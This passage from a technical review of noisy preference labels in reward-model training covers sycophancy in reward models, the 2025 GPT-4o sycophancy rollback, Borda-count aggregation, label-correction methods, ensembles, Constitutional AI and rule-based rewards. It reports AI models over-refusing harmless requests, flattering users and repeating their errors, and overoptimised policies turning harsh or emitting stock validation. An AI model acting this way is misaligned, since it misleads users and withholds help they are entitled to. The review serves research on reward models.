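The same team tested the reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic chat model, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored an answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure therefore probably reflects a bias toward detail as well as toward agreement. The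 researchers also made the test deliberately severe by picking each false answer as the most appealing of 4,096 attempts.

Crowdworkers usually preferred the explained correction too, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so they had no reason to feel flattered, and they could not look anything up. Their errors suggest that labellers can reward sycophancy simply because a well-written falsehood persuades them.

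Training on such preferences had mixed effects. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model increasingly slanted its feedback towards the user's taste and repeated the user's mistakes. Yet using the same reward model to choose the best of several answers made some kinds of sycophancy less common. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels were not its only source.

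Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguished sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right, which earlier work had often not done. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. They then took the share of comparisons in which the winning answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

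| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate, which weakens the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Their conclusion fits HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena, where visitors favoured agreement most when the user's moral claim was invalid. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries, labellers slightly favoured responses that resisted such claims.

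These gaps do not isolate the effect of agreement, because the more agreeable answer may also have been clearer or more detailed. Even a small average gap can matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia proved that even slight optimisation amplifies a higher average score for agreement with false beliefs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a reward model to score agreement highly in general.

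### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the causes.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

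OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the sycophantic model, and none of its deployment checks tested specifically for sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. User trials are a poor check on a model trained on user ratings, because both measure what users like at the time.

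OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company did not publish a test that removed only the ratings. The case is good evidence that user approval can hide a serious fault, but weaker evidence about how much of the fault came from the ratings.

More ratings from the same users would not have removed a preference for agreeable answers. More labels can help with a shared bias only where most people still choose correctly. Where most people choose wrongly, correcting the bias takes labels from people with the time and knowledge to notice the problem.

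### One score for people who disagree

Combining preferences can also introduce errors, even if every label accurately records what somebody wants. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity.

With hidden context, standard training provably ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited labels, a network that can fit any set of scores, and comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs.

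Suppose a user asks for feedback on a business plan. Answer A is blunt, B is gentle, and C is vague praise. Sixty percent of labellers prefer A to B and B to C. The other forty percent prefer B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 0 |
| B (gentle) | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 0.31 |
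| C (vague praise) | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | −1.24 |

The reward model ranks B first, so a policy trained against it will learn to write gentle feedback, although 60% of people prefer A to B. The fitted scores imply that only 42% do. Collecting more labels would not change the percentages or the scores.

B wins only because everyone prefers it to C, which nobody ranks first. Without C in the dataset, A would win. A developer can therefore change which group's preference prevails by including more weak answers of a certain kind. The sixty labellers who favour A could also make it win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that standard training gives people this incentive to misreport.

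Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to American universities. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal award for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 points. The average user gains 3.2 points, yet 80% of the labels oppose including it. If the low-income students gained only 2 points, the average user would lose 0.4 points, but the labels would not change. No training method can distinguish the two cases using only the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which answer has the higher average benefit.

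### The case for averaging

Averaging works well for much of what people call noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training ranks answers by their average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently from one answer to the next. Slips and wavering judgements may nearly meet this condition. Some apparent clashes of values may meet it too, if Ghafouri and colleagues are right that many labels do not record settled preferences.

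The Borda count also has merits as a compromise. In the business-plan example, everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% of people consider A the worst answer, so a developer that offers one chatbot to everybody might reasonably choose B. Giving full weight to strength of feeling would let a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI accepted that no single default could suit all of its 500 million weekly users. The objection to standard training is that it produces a compromise the developer never decided on.

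A network can sometimes recover context that the labels omit. In HH-RLHF, for instance, the reward model does not see whether a worker was judging helpfulness or harm. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one kind of label did much worse than chance on the other, but that a model trained on both could learn when to help and when to refuse. Larger models did this better. The user's request probably indicates which standard the worker was using.

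Requests with a disguised purpose lack that clue. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25% for a model trained on both. The combined model was nearly as good as the helpfulness model at judging ordinary requests, so averaging the two kinds of labels worked tolerably for those requests but poorly for jailbreaks.

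### What reward models favour

Since 2025, researchers have directly tested which values finished reward models favour. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes an audit in which ten open reward models scored every possible one-token reply to value-laden questions (a token is a word or part of a word). Models trained for similar purposes gave very different scores. The scores also changed with the wording of the question, in ways that resemble human biases, and common words scored higher than they deserved.

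Some of the models showed biases towards particular identity groups, which the researchers suggest harmlessness training may have caused unintentionally. Labellers may penalise offensive remarks about a group, and the reward model may then learn to give low scores to any mention of the group. However, the audit used one-token replies, which are unlike the answers in most preference datasets, so it may partly measure how reward models score unfamiliar text.

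*EVALUESTEER* (2025) uses longer answers and varies their values and style separately. Without any information about the user, the reward models systematically preferred answers with secular values and an emphasis on self-expression, two dimensions that researchers use to compare countries in the World Values Survey. When one answer had the preferred values and the other had the preferred style, the reward models tended to choose the one with the preferred style. The preference for secular answers departs only from the values of people who do not share it, so it cannot be called an error until a developer says whom the model should represent. Choosing style over values is harder to defend in a model that is supposed to learn values.

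Neither audit shows that labellers caused these preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses controlled training experiments to trace some of them to the language model from which a reward model starts. A developer who finds an unwanted value in a reward model therefore cannot assume that it came from the labels. Training reward models from several language models on the same labels would help separate the two sources and would show whether relabelling the data is likely to help.

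## Which corrections for noisy labels work?

Developers can discard suspect labels, buy more labels, change the loss so that wrong labels have less effect, or combine several reward models. Each of these approaches has helped in some experiments, though researchers often tested them on label errors they had added themselves.

### Discarding labels

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried discarding the least reliable labels or labellers, but this did not help and generally made their reward model less accurate. Labellers recorded each choice on a nine-point confidence scale. For each labeller, the team calculated the confidence level above which labels should match a researcher's choice 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful for training the reward model than the others but were still worth including.

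A rough calculation shows why a poor label can be worth keeping. Random flips at a rate e shrink the average update to 1 − 2e of its size but not the variation between labels, so adding a small batch of worse labels makes the overall signal clearer only if

1 − 2 × (error rate of worse labels) > ½ × (1 − 2 × (error rate of better labels))

If 15% of the more reliable labels are wrong, the less reliable ones are worth keeping until about 32% of them are wrong. OpenAI's labellers matched researchers 73% of the time overall. If they matched 80% of the time on the half of the labels they were more confident about, they would have matched 66% of the time on the other half. When the two groups are the same size, the less reliable labels are worth keeping if they match more than about 62% of the time, so discarding the less confident half would have done harm.

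In HH-RLHF, by contrast, the two fifths of labels that the Fudan models scored as least reliable did harm or added almost nothing. Discarding such labels should help, and *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (2025) found that it did. Lin, Lu and colleagues trained a reward model on about 120,000 HH-RLHF comparisons, measured the gap between its two scores for each pair, and kept the pairs with the largest gaps. They then trained a new reward model on those pairs and used it to train a policy. GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with the answers that crowdworkers had chosen in the test data.

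| Starting model | Win rate with all labels | Best random subset | Best subset with large gaps | Share of pairs in that subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Each subset column shows the best result among several subset sizes, which inflates the scores in both columns. Mistral gained 4.5 points when a random two fifths of its data was removed, so chance and choosing the best size could account for several points. The large-gap subsets still beat the random ones by 6 to 9 points on all three models.

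However, the new reward models were no better at predicting test labels. Their score gaps widened because the filter had removed closely matched pairs, which keep the gaps small. Wider gaps weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, so the policy moves further from its starting point. Some of the higher win rate may come from this stronger optimisation, which a developer could get more easily by lowering β. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence would separate this effect from any improvement in the reward models.

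Lin and colleagues also offer a proof that large gaps bring the training loss closer to its ideal value, but one step is doubtful. The proof treats the probability of a label and the size of the score gap as unrelated, although the Bradley-Terry formula makes one determine the other. Without that step, the squared error for a pair is

(1 − sigmoid(gap))² × gap²

This is zero for an exact tie, highest at a gap of about 1.3, and small again beyond 3. The proof therefore doesn't justify removing the closest pairs, and the experiment is better evidence than the theory.

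Filtering can also change which qualities a reward model scores highly. Gooding and Mansoor drew four sets of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summaries and trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each. The model trained on a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate, ahead of those trained on the highest-agreement set and a random sample. The model trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the least accurate. They then compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation where 1 means the two orderings are the same.

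| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

When everyone agrees on a pair, the two responses may differ in an obvious way, such as one containing a false statement, and a model may learn little from them about which details matter. That would explain why the high-agreement model did well on consistency and less well on relevance. But the random sample also contained a range of agreement levels, and its model scored twice as high on consistency as the one trained on pairs chosen to span that range, so results from sets of 2,000 pairs seem to vary a good deal by chance.

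These results are compatible. A developer with trained labellers and a modest dataset should keep nearly all the labels, since even hesitant ones carry information, while a developer with a large set of unsupervised crowd labels can discard those that carry none. Discarding too much is harmful in both cases. Win rates fell when Lin and colleagues kept less than about half the data, and they suspected that the model learned an oversimplified preference from the remaining pairs.

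### A second label or a new pair?

OpenAI usually bought one label per comparison, although a majority of three matched researchers more often. If 17% of labels are wrong at random, a majority of three is wrong about 8% of the time. On close pairs, that majority gives about as much signal as 1.6 single labels but costs as much as three. The 1.6 figure rises as labels get noisier but never exceeds 2.25, so if the goal is to teach the reward model general rules, the money is better spent labeling three new pairs.

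Estimating the split of opinion on each pair is even more expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that when between 30% and 70% of people prefer one answer, a developer needs 28 to 97 labels to measure that share to within 10 percentage points, depending on the certainty required. Training a reward model does not require this precision on every pair, because it can combine information from similar pairs.

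Collecting several labels per pair is more useful where a single wrong label does lasting damage. A network can memorise a lone label and widen the score gap indefinitely, but if it trains on all three labels from a two-to-one vote, the gap that minimises the loss for that pair is only 0.69. Repeated labels are also the only direct way to find out which pairs people disagree on. They are useful in test sets too, where unreliable labels can lead a developer to keep the wrong reward model. Stiennon and colleagues compromised by drawing 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool. Collecting more votes from the same people does not remove a bias they share.

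### Margins, smoothing and soft labels

Instead of choosing which labels to keep, a developer can change how much the reward model trusts each one. Meta did this for Llama 2 with the strength ratings its labellers gave. *Beyond Binary Preferences* gives the formula:

loss = −log sigmoid(margin − m)

One version that Meta tried set the margin m to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". For a pair labeled "significantly better", training then keeps widening the gap between the two scores until the chosen answer leads by well over 3 points.

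A margin term uses information that a win-or-loss label discards, but it doesn't protect against wrong labels. If 17% of the "significantly better" labels point the wrong way, the ordinary loss produces a reward gap of 1.59, while a margin of 3 raises the gap to about 4.4. The larger gap is an improvement if labellers reserve the top rating for clear cases and seldom get them wrong, but it makes the reward model overconfident if they use that rating carelessly.

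Label smoothing works in the opposite direction, by treating every label as slightly doubtful:

loss = −(1 − a) × log p − a × log(1 − p)

Here p is the model's probability for the recorded choice and a is a small constant. The label stops pushing p up once p reaches 1 − a, so with a at 5% the reward gap on a single pair stops growing at 2.9. Smoothing limits how firmly a network can memorise a wrong label, but still trains the network towards it. Raising a to 1 reverses the label, which is how Wang and colleagues at Fudan describe label flipping.

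Their own method sets the doubt separately for each pair. They averaged the margins from ten reward models and trained a new one towards a soft label:

target probability for the recorded choice = sigmoid(average margin)

For the pair where a crowdworker preferred "That's a tough one" to detailed study tips, the average margin was −5.86, so the target is 0.3% and the label is effectively reversed. For the two near-identical questions about running, the target is 50%. In a third pair, one answer refuses to give a singer's home address and the other supplies one. The average margin was 9.16 in favour of the refusal, so the target is almost 100%.

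In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained policies against each kind of reward model and compared those policies with ordinary RLHF on 100 prompts per test. GPT-4-turbo judged the responses. The figures are wins, ties and losses.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin from the ten models | 22, 72, 6 | 21, 58, 21 | 65, 10, 25 |
| Flipping the most contradicted labels | 66, 24, 10 | 20, 60, 20 | 53, 5, 42 |
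| Flipping, then adding the margin | 59, 35, 6 | 28, 56, 16 | 67, 8, 25 |
| Soft labels | 69, 24, 7 | 24, 60, 16 | 64, 8, 28 |

The harmlessness result is far too large to be due to chance. Flipping alone produced nearly all of the gain, which suggests that the gain came from reversing bad labels. On helpfulness, soft labels won 24 comparisons and lost 16. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. On summaries, where the labels were cleaner, flipping helped little and most of the gain came from the margin.

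Soft labels also raised the score on MT-bench, a set of open-ended questions, from 5.82 to 6.32 out of 10, and won 55.3% of comparisons on the harder Arena-Hard test. Answers on Arena-Hard grew from 338 to 386 tokens on average, so a judge's bias toward longer answers may have contributed. The method's main practical weakness is that it requires training ten reward models to prepare the labels for an eleventh. The eleventh also learns to reproduce the average of the other ten, including any bias they share.

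### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows how often labels flip, it can design a loss that is right on average. Write loss(A) for the ordinary loss when the label is A, and loss(B) when it is B. The aim is to find corrected losses whose average over the flips equals the loss on the true label:

(1 − e) × corrected(A) + e × corrected(B) = loss(A)

(1 − e) × corrected(B) + e × corrected(A) = loss(B)

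Solving the two equations gives

corrected(A) = ((1 − e) × loss(A) − e × loss(B)) ÷ (1 − 2e)

and the same for B with the letters exchanged. The method needs e to be below one half. With unlimited labels and the right value of e, the reward model learns the gaps it would have learned from clean labels.

The developer has to guess the error rate e, though. If the guess is g, the reward model learns as though the share of labels for A were (recorded share − g) ÷ (1 − 2g). The table shows the gaps it learns when the true error rate is 17%.

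| Guessed error rate | True gap of 1 | True gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0.63 | 1.38 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.93 |
| 17% (correct) | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 6.13 |
| 25% | 1.42 | Grows without limit |
| 35% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Guessing too low a noise rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, which is no worse than doing nothing. Guessing too high is more dangerous. At 20%, only three points too high, the larger gap doubles, and at 25% the formula implies that more than 100% of people prefer A. Published estimates for HH-RLHF range from under 10% to nearly 40%, so a developer should guess low.

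If uneven errors have reversed the order of two answers, the correction cannot restore it, even with a perfect guess. The correction applies the same increasing function to every recorded share, so the answer with the larger recorded share against a common rival still has the larger gap over that rival afterward.

When each pair has only one label, the corrected loss also encourages the network to memorise labels, whether they are right or wrong. The gradient from each label has size 1 − p + e ÷ (1 − 2e), where p is the probability the network gives to that label and e is the error rate. With an error rate of 17%, the gradient is still 0.26 when the label is perfectly fitted, so the network can keep lowering its loss without limit by becoming more confident in the labels it was given. The correction's guarantee holds for an average over many labels on the same pair, which most datasets do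 not have.

Xu and colleagues avoid this by building the error rate into the prediction instead:

loss = −log((1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p))

This loss cannot fall below −log(1 − e), so memorising labels can lower it only by a limited amount. With unlimited labels and a correct e, minimising it gives the same gaps.

Results differ on which version is better. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the first correction, with a single rate for all pairs, fell below chance when 40% of labels were flipped. Pan and colleagues used a small set of trusted labels to estimate a separate rate for each answer in their tests of CleanRM, and found the first correction better on all three datasets. On HelpSteer it explained 34% of the variation in clean labels, against 23% for the second. Two likely reasons are that the rates were accurate and that Pan and colleagues stopped training when validation results stopped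 improving, which left less time to memorise labels.

### Combining reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They repeated OpenAI's experiments with a larger "gold" reward model in place of people, and added a version in which 25% of the labels were wrong. They scored each answer by the lowest score any model gave it, or by the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. With either method, an answer that one model overrates because of a quirk gains little unless the other models share that quirk.

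With best-of-n sampling, both rules almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved final quality by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimisation, and combining them with a small KL penalty prevented it. These results held with and without the added noise, so the ensemble was correcting errors that arise even when the labels are perfect.

Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of several reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. In summarisation, a policy trained against the averaged model beat one trained against a single unaveraged model 79.4% of the time. They argue that averaging preserves what the models learned in common and weakens what each memorised separately.

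Neither technique removes errors that all the models share. Take the earlier example of choosing the best of 16 answers, where quality and reward model error vary equally and the winner's true quality averages 1.25. Suppose half of the error variance comes from the random seed and half from labels that every model trained on. Averaging five models raises the winner's quality to 1.40. Averaging a thousand raises it only to 1.44, compared with 1.77 for a perfect reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members made similar mistakes. Ensembles did better when their members differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning.

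Disagreement between models is also a poor way to identify doubtful labels. Among the ten models at Fudan, the standard deviation of the margin was 0.22 for the nearly identical questions about running and 0.99 for the pair about the singer's address. Wang and colleagues found that the largest disagreements mainly involved strong preferences. The models ranked the answers the same way but gave different margins, so a penalty for disagreement can fall on answers whose ranking is not in dispute.

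### Estimating errors pair by pair

Methods from 2025 and 2026 try to estimate how reliable each label is. Xu and colleagues predict the chance that a label is flipped from the length of the two answers, how unlikely they are under the language model, and the gap between their scores. They update this predictor and the policy in turn, but the predictor needs to start training first. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy fell from 99% to 85% without this early start.

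A correction can make a model much more accurate while improving its answers only slightly. When Xu and colleagues flipped 40% of the UltraFeedback labels, their method greatly improved a small model's accuracy on clean comparisons but raised its win rate against the starting model only from 64% to 70%. With no added flips, the win rate was 67% with or without the correction. Larger models benefited more. With 40% of labels flipped, the correction raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 35% to 59%. Ordinary training had made the model worse than its starting point, and the correction prevented this.

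SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues published in 2026, looks for labels that clash with those on similar texts. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. Here it matches recorded labels with the reward model's predictions, and the cost of a match is

cost = distance between the two texts + disagreement between the label and the prediction

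A correct label is usually easy to match, because the model gives similar texts similar scores. The method has to match only a fixed share of the labels, and training ignores those that are hardest to match. The best share was roughly one minus the error rate, so the developer again has to estimate that rate.

CleanRM, a later method from 2026, uses its small set of trusted labels to estimate, for each answer, the chance that it was labeled bad if it is good and the chance that it was labeled good if it is bad. It adjusts these estimates until the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels on similar texts, then applies the first corrected loss. Pan and colleagues compared it with SelectiveRM and with TrainRef, the strongest of the other methods that use trusted labels. The figures are the share of variation in clean labels that each reward model explains.

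| Method | Trusted labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | None | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 5% | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 5% | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

SelectiveRM achieved most of the improvement without any trusted labels. The trusted set helped more when noise was heavier, and made almost no difference when 5% of labels were wrong. The trusted set also made policies safer. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, a policy based on Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 with no correction, 0.727 with SelectiveRM and 0.794 with CleanRM.

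These tests make the trusted labels look more useful than they may be in practice. Pan and colleagues took the trusted labels from the original dataset before corrupting the rest, so they matched the truth by construction. A developer's experts would make mistakes and might apply different standards from crowd workers. SelectiveRM and CleanRM also learn from ratings of single answers rather than comparisons between answers.

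Developers can also collect better information in the first place. *Beyond Binary Preferences* keeps the labellers' strength ratings but replaces Meta's hand-picked margins with cut points that the model learns:

P(rating is k or lower) = sigmoid(cut point k − score gap)

A "slightly better" label then indicates a small gap in scores, so a close pair can stay in the dataset without pushing its scores far apart. The learned cut points between rating levels also adjust for consistent exaggeration. When the researchers shifted every rating by one level, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 81% and 85%, compared with 84% before the shift.

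The advantage over simpler methods is uneven. Across three language models and two datasets, the main version of the paper's method beat all three hand-tuned alternatives on RewardBench in three of the six combinations. With Llama it averaged 84.3%, against 80.2% for fixed margins, but with Zephyr on the same data it averaged 76.8%, against 80.7% for fixed soft labels.

The paper also reports that when its Llama model ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap between the two scores was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for the ordinary loss. Part of that difference may come from the scale of the scores, since the method penalises large cut points and so keeps all gaps small. The ordinary model also trained for eight passes over the data, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta stopped after one to avoid overfitting.

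### Which labels count as errors?

Every method needs a standard for deciding that a label is wrong. Soft labels use the average of other reward models, SelectiveRM uses the labels on similar texts, and CleanRM uses the judgment of whoever supplied the trusted set. The corrected losses need an error rate, which must come from one of these sources or a guess. None of these standards separates mistakes from sincere minority views.

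Suppose 80% of people want a chatbot to give frank medical prognoses and 20% want it to ask first. With accurate labels, ordinary training gives the frank answer a reward 1.39 higher than the alternative. If the developer assumes that the 20% are errors and corrects for them, the corrected estimate is that everyone prefers frankness, and the gap in reward grows without limit. Flipping the minority's labels has the same effect. The frank answer ranks first in every case, but after either correction, training a policy on the reward model will trade away much more for frankness, and the reward model will no longer show that people disagreed.

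Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, show how far this can go. Their method, which they tested on simulated robots, learns a trust value for each labeller:

P(labeller prefers A) = sigmoid(trust × (r(A) − r(B)))

The method gives labellers who choose at random a trust value near zero. It gives those who consistently oppose the learned reward a negative value, so each of their votes counts for the other option. This recovers useful information from a saboteur or someone who has misread the scale. But the formula fits equally well if every score and every trust value changes sign, so Hosseini and colleagues have to assume that most labellers are reliable. Under that assumption, the method found the correct sign in about 99% of their synthetic tests.

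In a dispute over values, that assumption makes the majority right by definition. The method would reverse the votes of a group that disagreed with the majority on every question. People who dissent on only one topic would keep a positive trust value because they agree with the majority on other topics, but the method would treat their views on that one topic as noise.

Using trusted labels lets the developer choose the standard for correcting the others. A developer who took its trusted labels from one of the three psychiatrists in the mental health study would correct the other two psychiatrists' labels towards that person's clinical philosophy. The developer may want this, but it is a decision about values that an error rate cannot justify.

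Developers can reduce the damage by checking suspect labels before changing them. Asking the original labellers to judge the flagged pairs again would help separate slips from settled views, but developers would also need to ask for their reasons before treating a repeated choice as an error. If developers record who gave each label, they can also check whether a filter removes far more labels from one group than from another.

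## What have developers put in place of crowd comparisons?

Besides filtering and correcting crowd comparisons, developers have since 2022 replaced some of them with trained specialists, lists of rules or criteria, programs that check answers automatically, and language models that apply written principles. Most of these give more consistent labels than a crowd. Whether the labels are also more accurate depends on who wrote the standard and how well the judge applies it.

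### An AI judge with written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chat model to avoid harm without any human labels about harm. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but for harmlessness the researchers wrote 16 short principles. Under one of them, an AI judge picks the reply more likely to come from a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person.

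The researchers first had a model trained only to be helpful answer 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. The model then criticised its answer in light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, four times per prompt. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh language model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model received both answers and one of the principles in a multiple-choice question. The researchers used the probability it gave to each option as the label. They mixed these AI labels with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained one reward model on the combined data, and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

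Bai and colleagues wanted to find out whether AI could help supervise AI, to make the aims of training readable, and to change those aims without collecting new labels. They also wanted to get rid of evasive answers, which Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded. The workers were asked only which reply was more harmful, and a reply such as "I can't answer that" is harmless. Their labels may therefore have been accurate, even though the question did not capture everything the developers wanted from a reply. Label noise was not among the reasons for replacing crowd comparisons.

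When crowdworkers compared the finished models, those trained on AI feedback were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained on human labels. But the test favoured the new method, because the researchers told these workers to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The workers whose labels had trained the other models never received that instruction. Collecting new human labels under it might have narrowed the gap.

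The judge's probabilities separate close wins from clear ones, and training on them worked much better than training on win-or-loss labels. The advantage shrank when the judge reasoned in writing before choosing. Its reasoning usually named a winner, so the probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers got better results by forcing them to stay between 40% and 60%. A target of 60% limits the reward gap on a single pair to log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41, so this discarded nearly all of the judge's apparent confidence.

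Overoptimisation also persisted. Policies trained for too long became harsh towards users, or told them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most of the hostile prompts.

### Rules for a grader

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a more detailed approach at OpenAI. They had seen labellers fall back on "personal biases" when instructions were loose. When ranking replies to users who had mentioned self-harm, some labellers in one experiment favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which does not help users in other countries.

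OpenAI's method breaks a policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, for example that it contains an apology, that it refuses, or that it criticises the user. A language model called the grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. Rules then say which combinations are best for each type of request. A request for criminal advice should get a short apology and a refusal, while a harmless question should get an answer. The developer adds the result to the ordinary reward:

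total reward = reward model's score + sum of (weight × probability that the statement is true)

A fitting procedure sets the weights so that, as far as possible, when the rules rank one answer above another, the better answer's total reward is at least 1 point higher. A language model generated the answers used for fitting. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

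Mu and colleagues compared three large models. The first two columns of numbers show judgments by researchers on the team, who did not know which model wrote each answer. The last column shows automated judgments on unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Safe answers to unsafe WildChat prompts |
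|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The model trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused 15% of harmless requests. The labellers were probably not careless, because they knew the policies and had worked on similar prompts for months. The first model trained on their labels refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to a gap in the data. Only a third of the data on harmless requests included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model was trained on few comparisons in which a refusal lost. They added stock refusals to fill the gap, and the table shows the model trained on the resulting data.

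The worst failure therefore came from poor coverage rather than disagreement, and better-chosen human comparisons could repair much of it. Rules have an advantage because they apply to every answer the policy writes during training. If the policy refuses a harmless request, it loses reward at once, even if no dataset includes such a refusal. Rules are also quicker to correct, because a change to the grader's instructions takes effect on all the data, while a change to labellers' instructions may mean collecting the labels again.

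But the developer then inherits the grader's errors. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly. The smallest judged 44% correctly, below the 50% that random guessing would average, so it was not merely guessing. Policies trained with small graders mostly learned to refuse, and needless refusals became rarer with larger graders. Mu and colleagues warn that shifting feedback from people to language models could magnify the models' biases. They also expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as judging an essay.

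### Rubrics written by the public

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, often written for one particular prompt. An answer's score depends on how many criteria it meets. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI project that had members of the public write the criteria. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of a set of contested prompts. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. Language models filtered out unclear or irrelevant entries, leaving 986 prompts with about 15 criteria each.

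Unlike a comparison, the criteria show what people disagree about. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include the Islamic context, so an answer can hardly satisfy both.

To turn the criteria into a score, somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Hitzig and colleagues used

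weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

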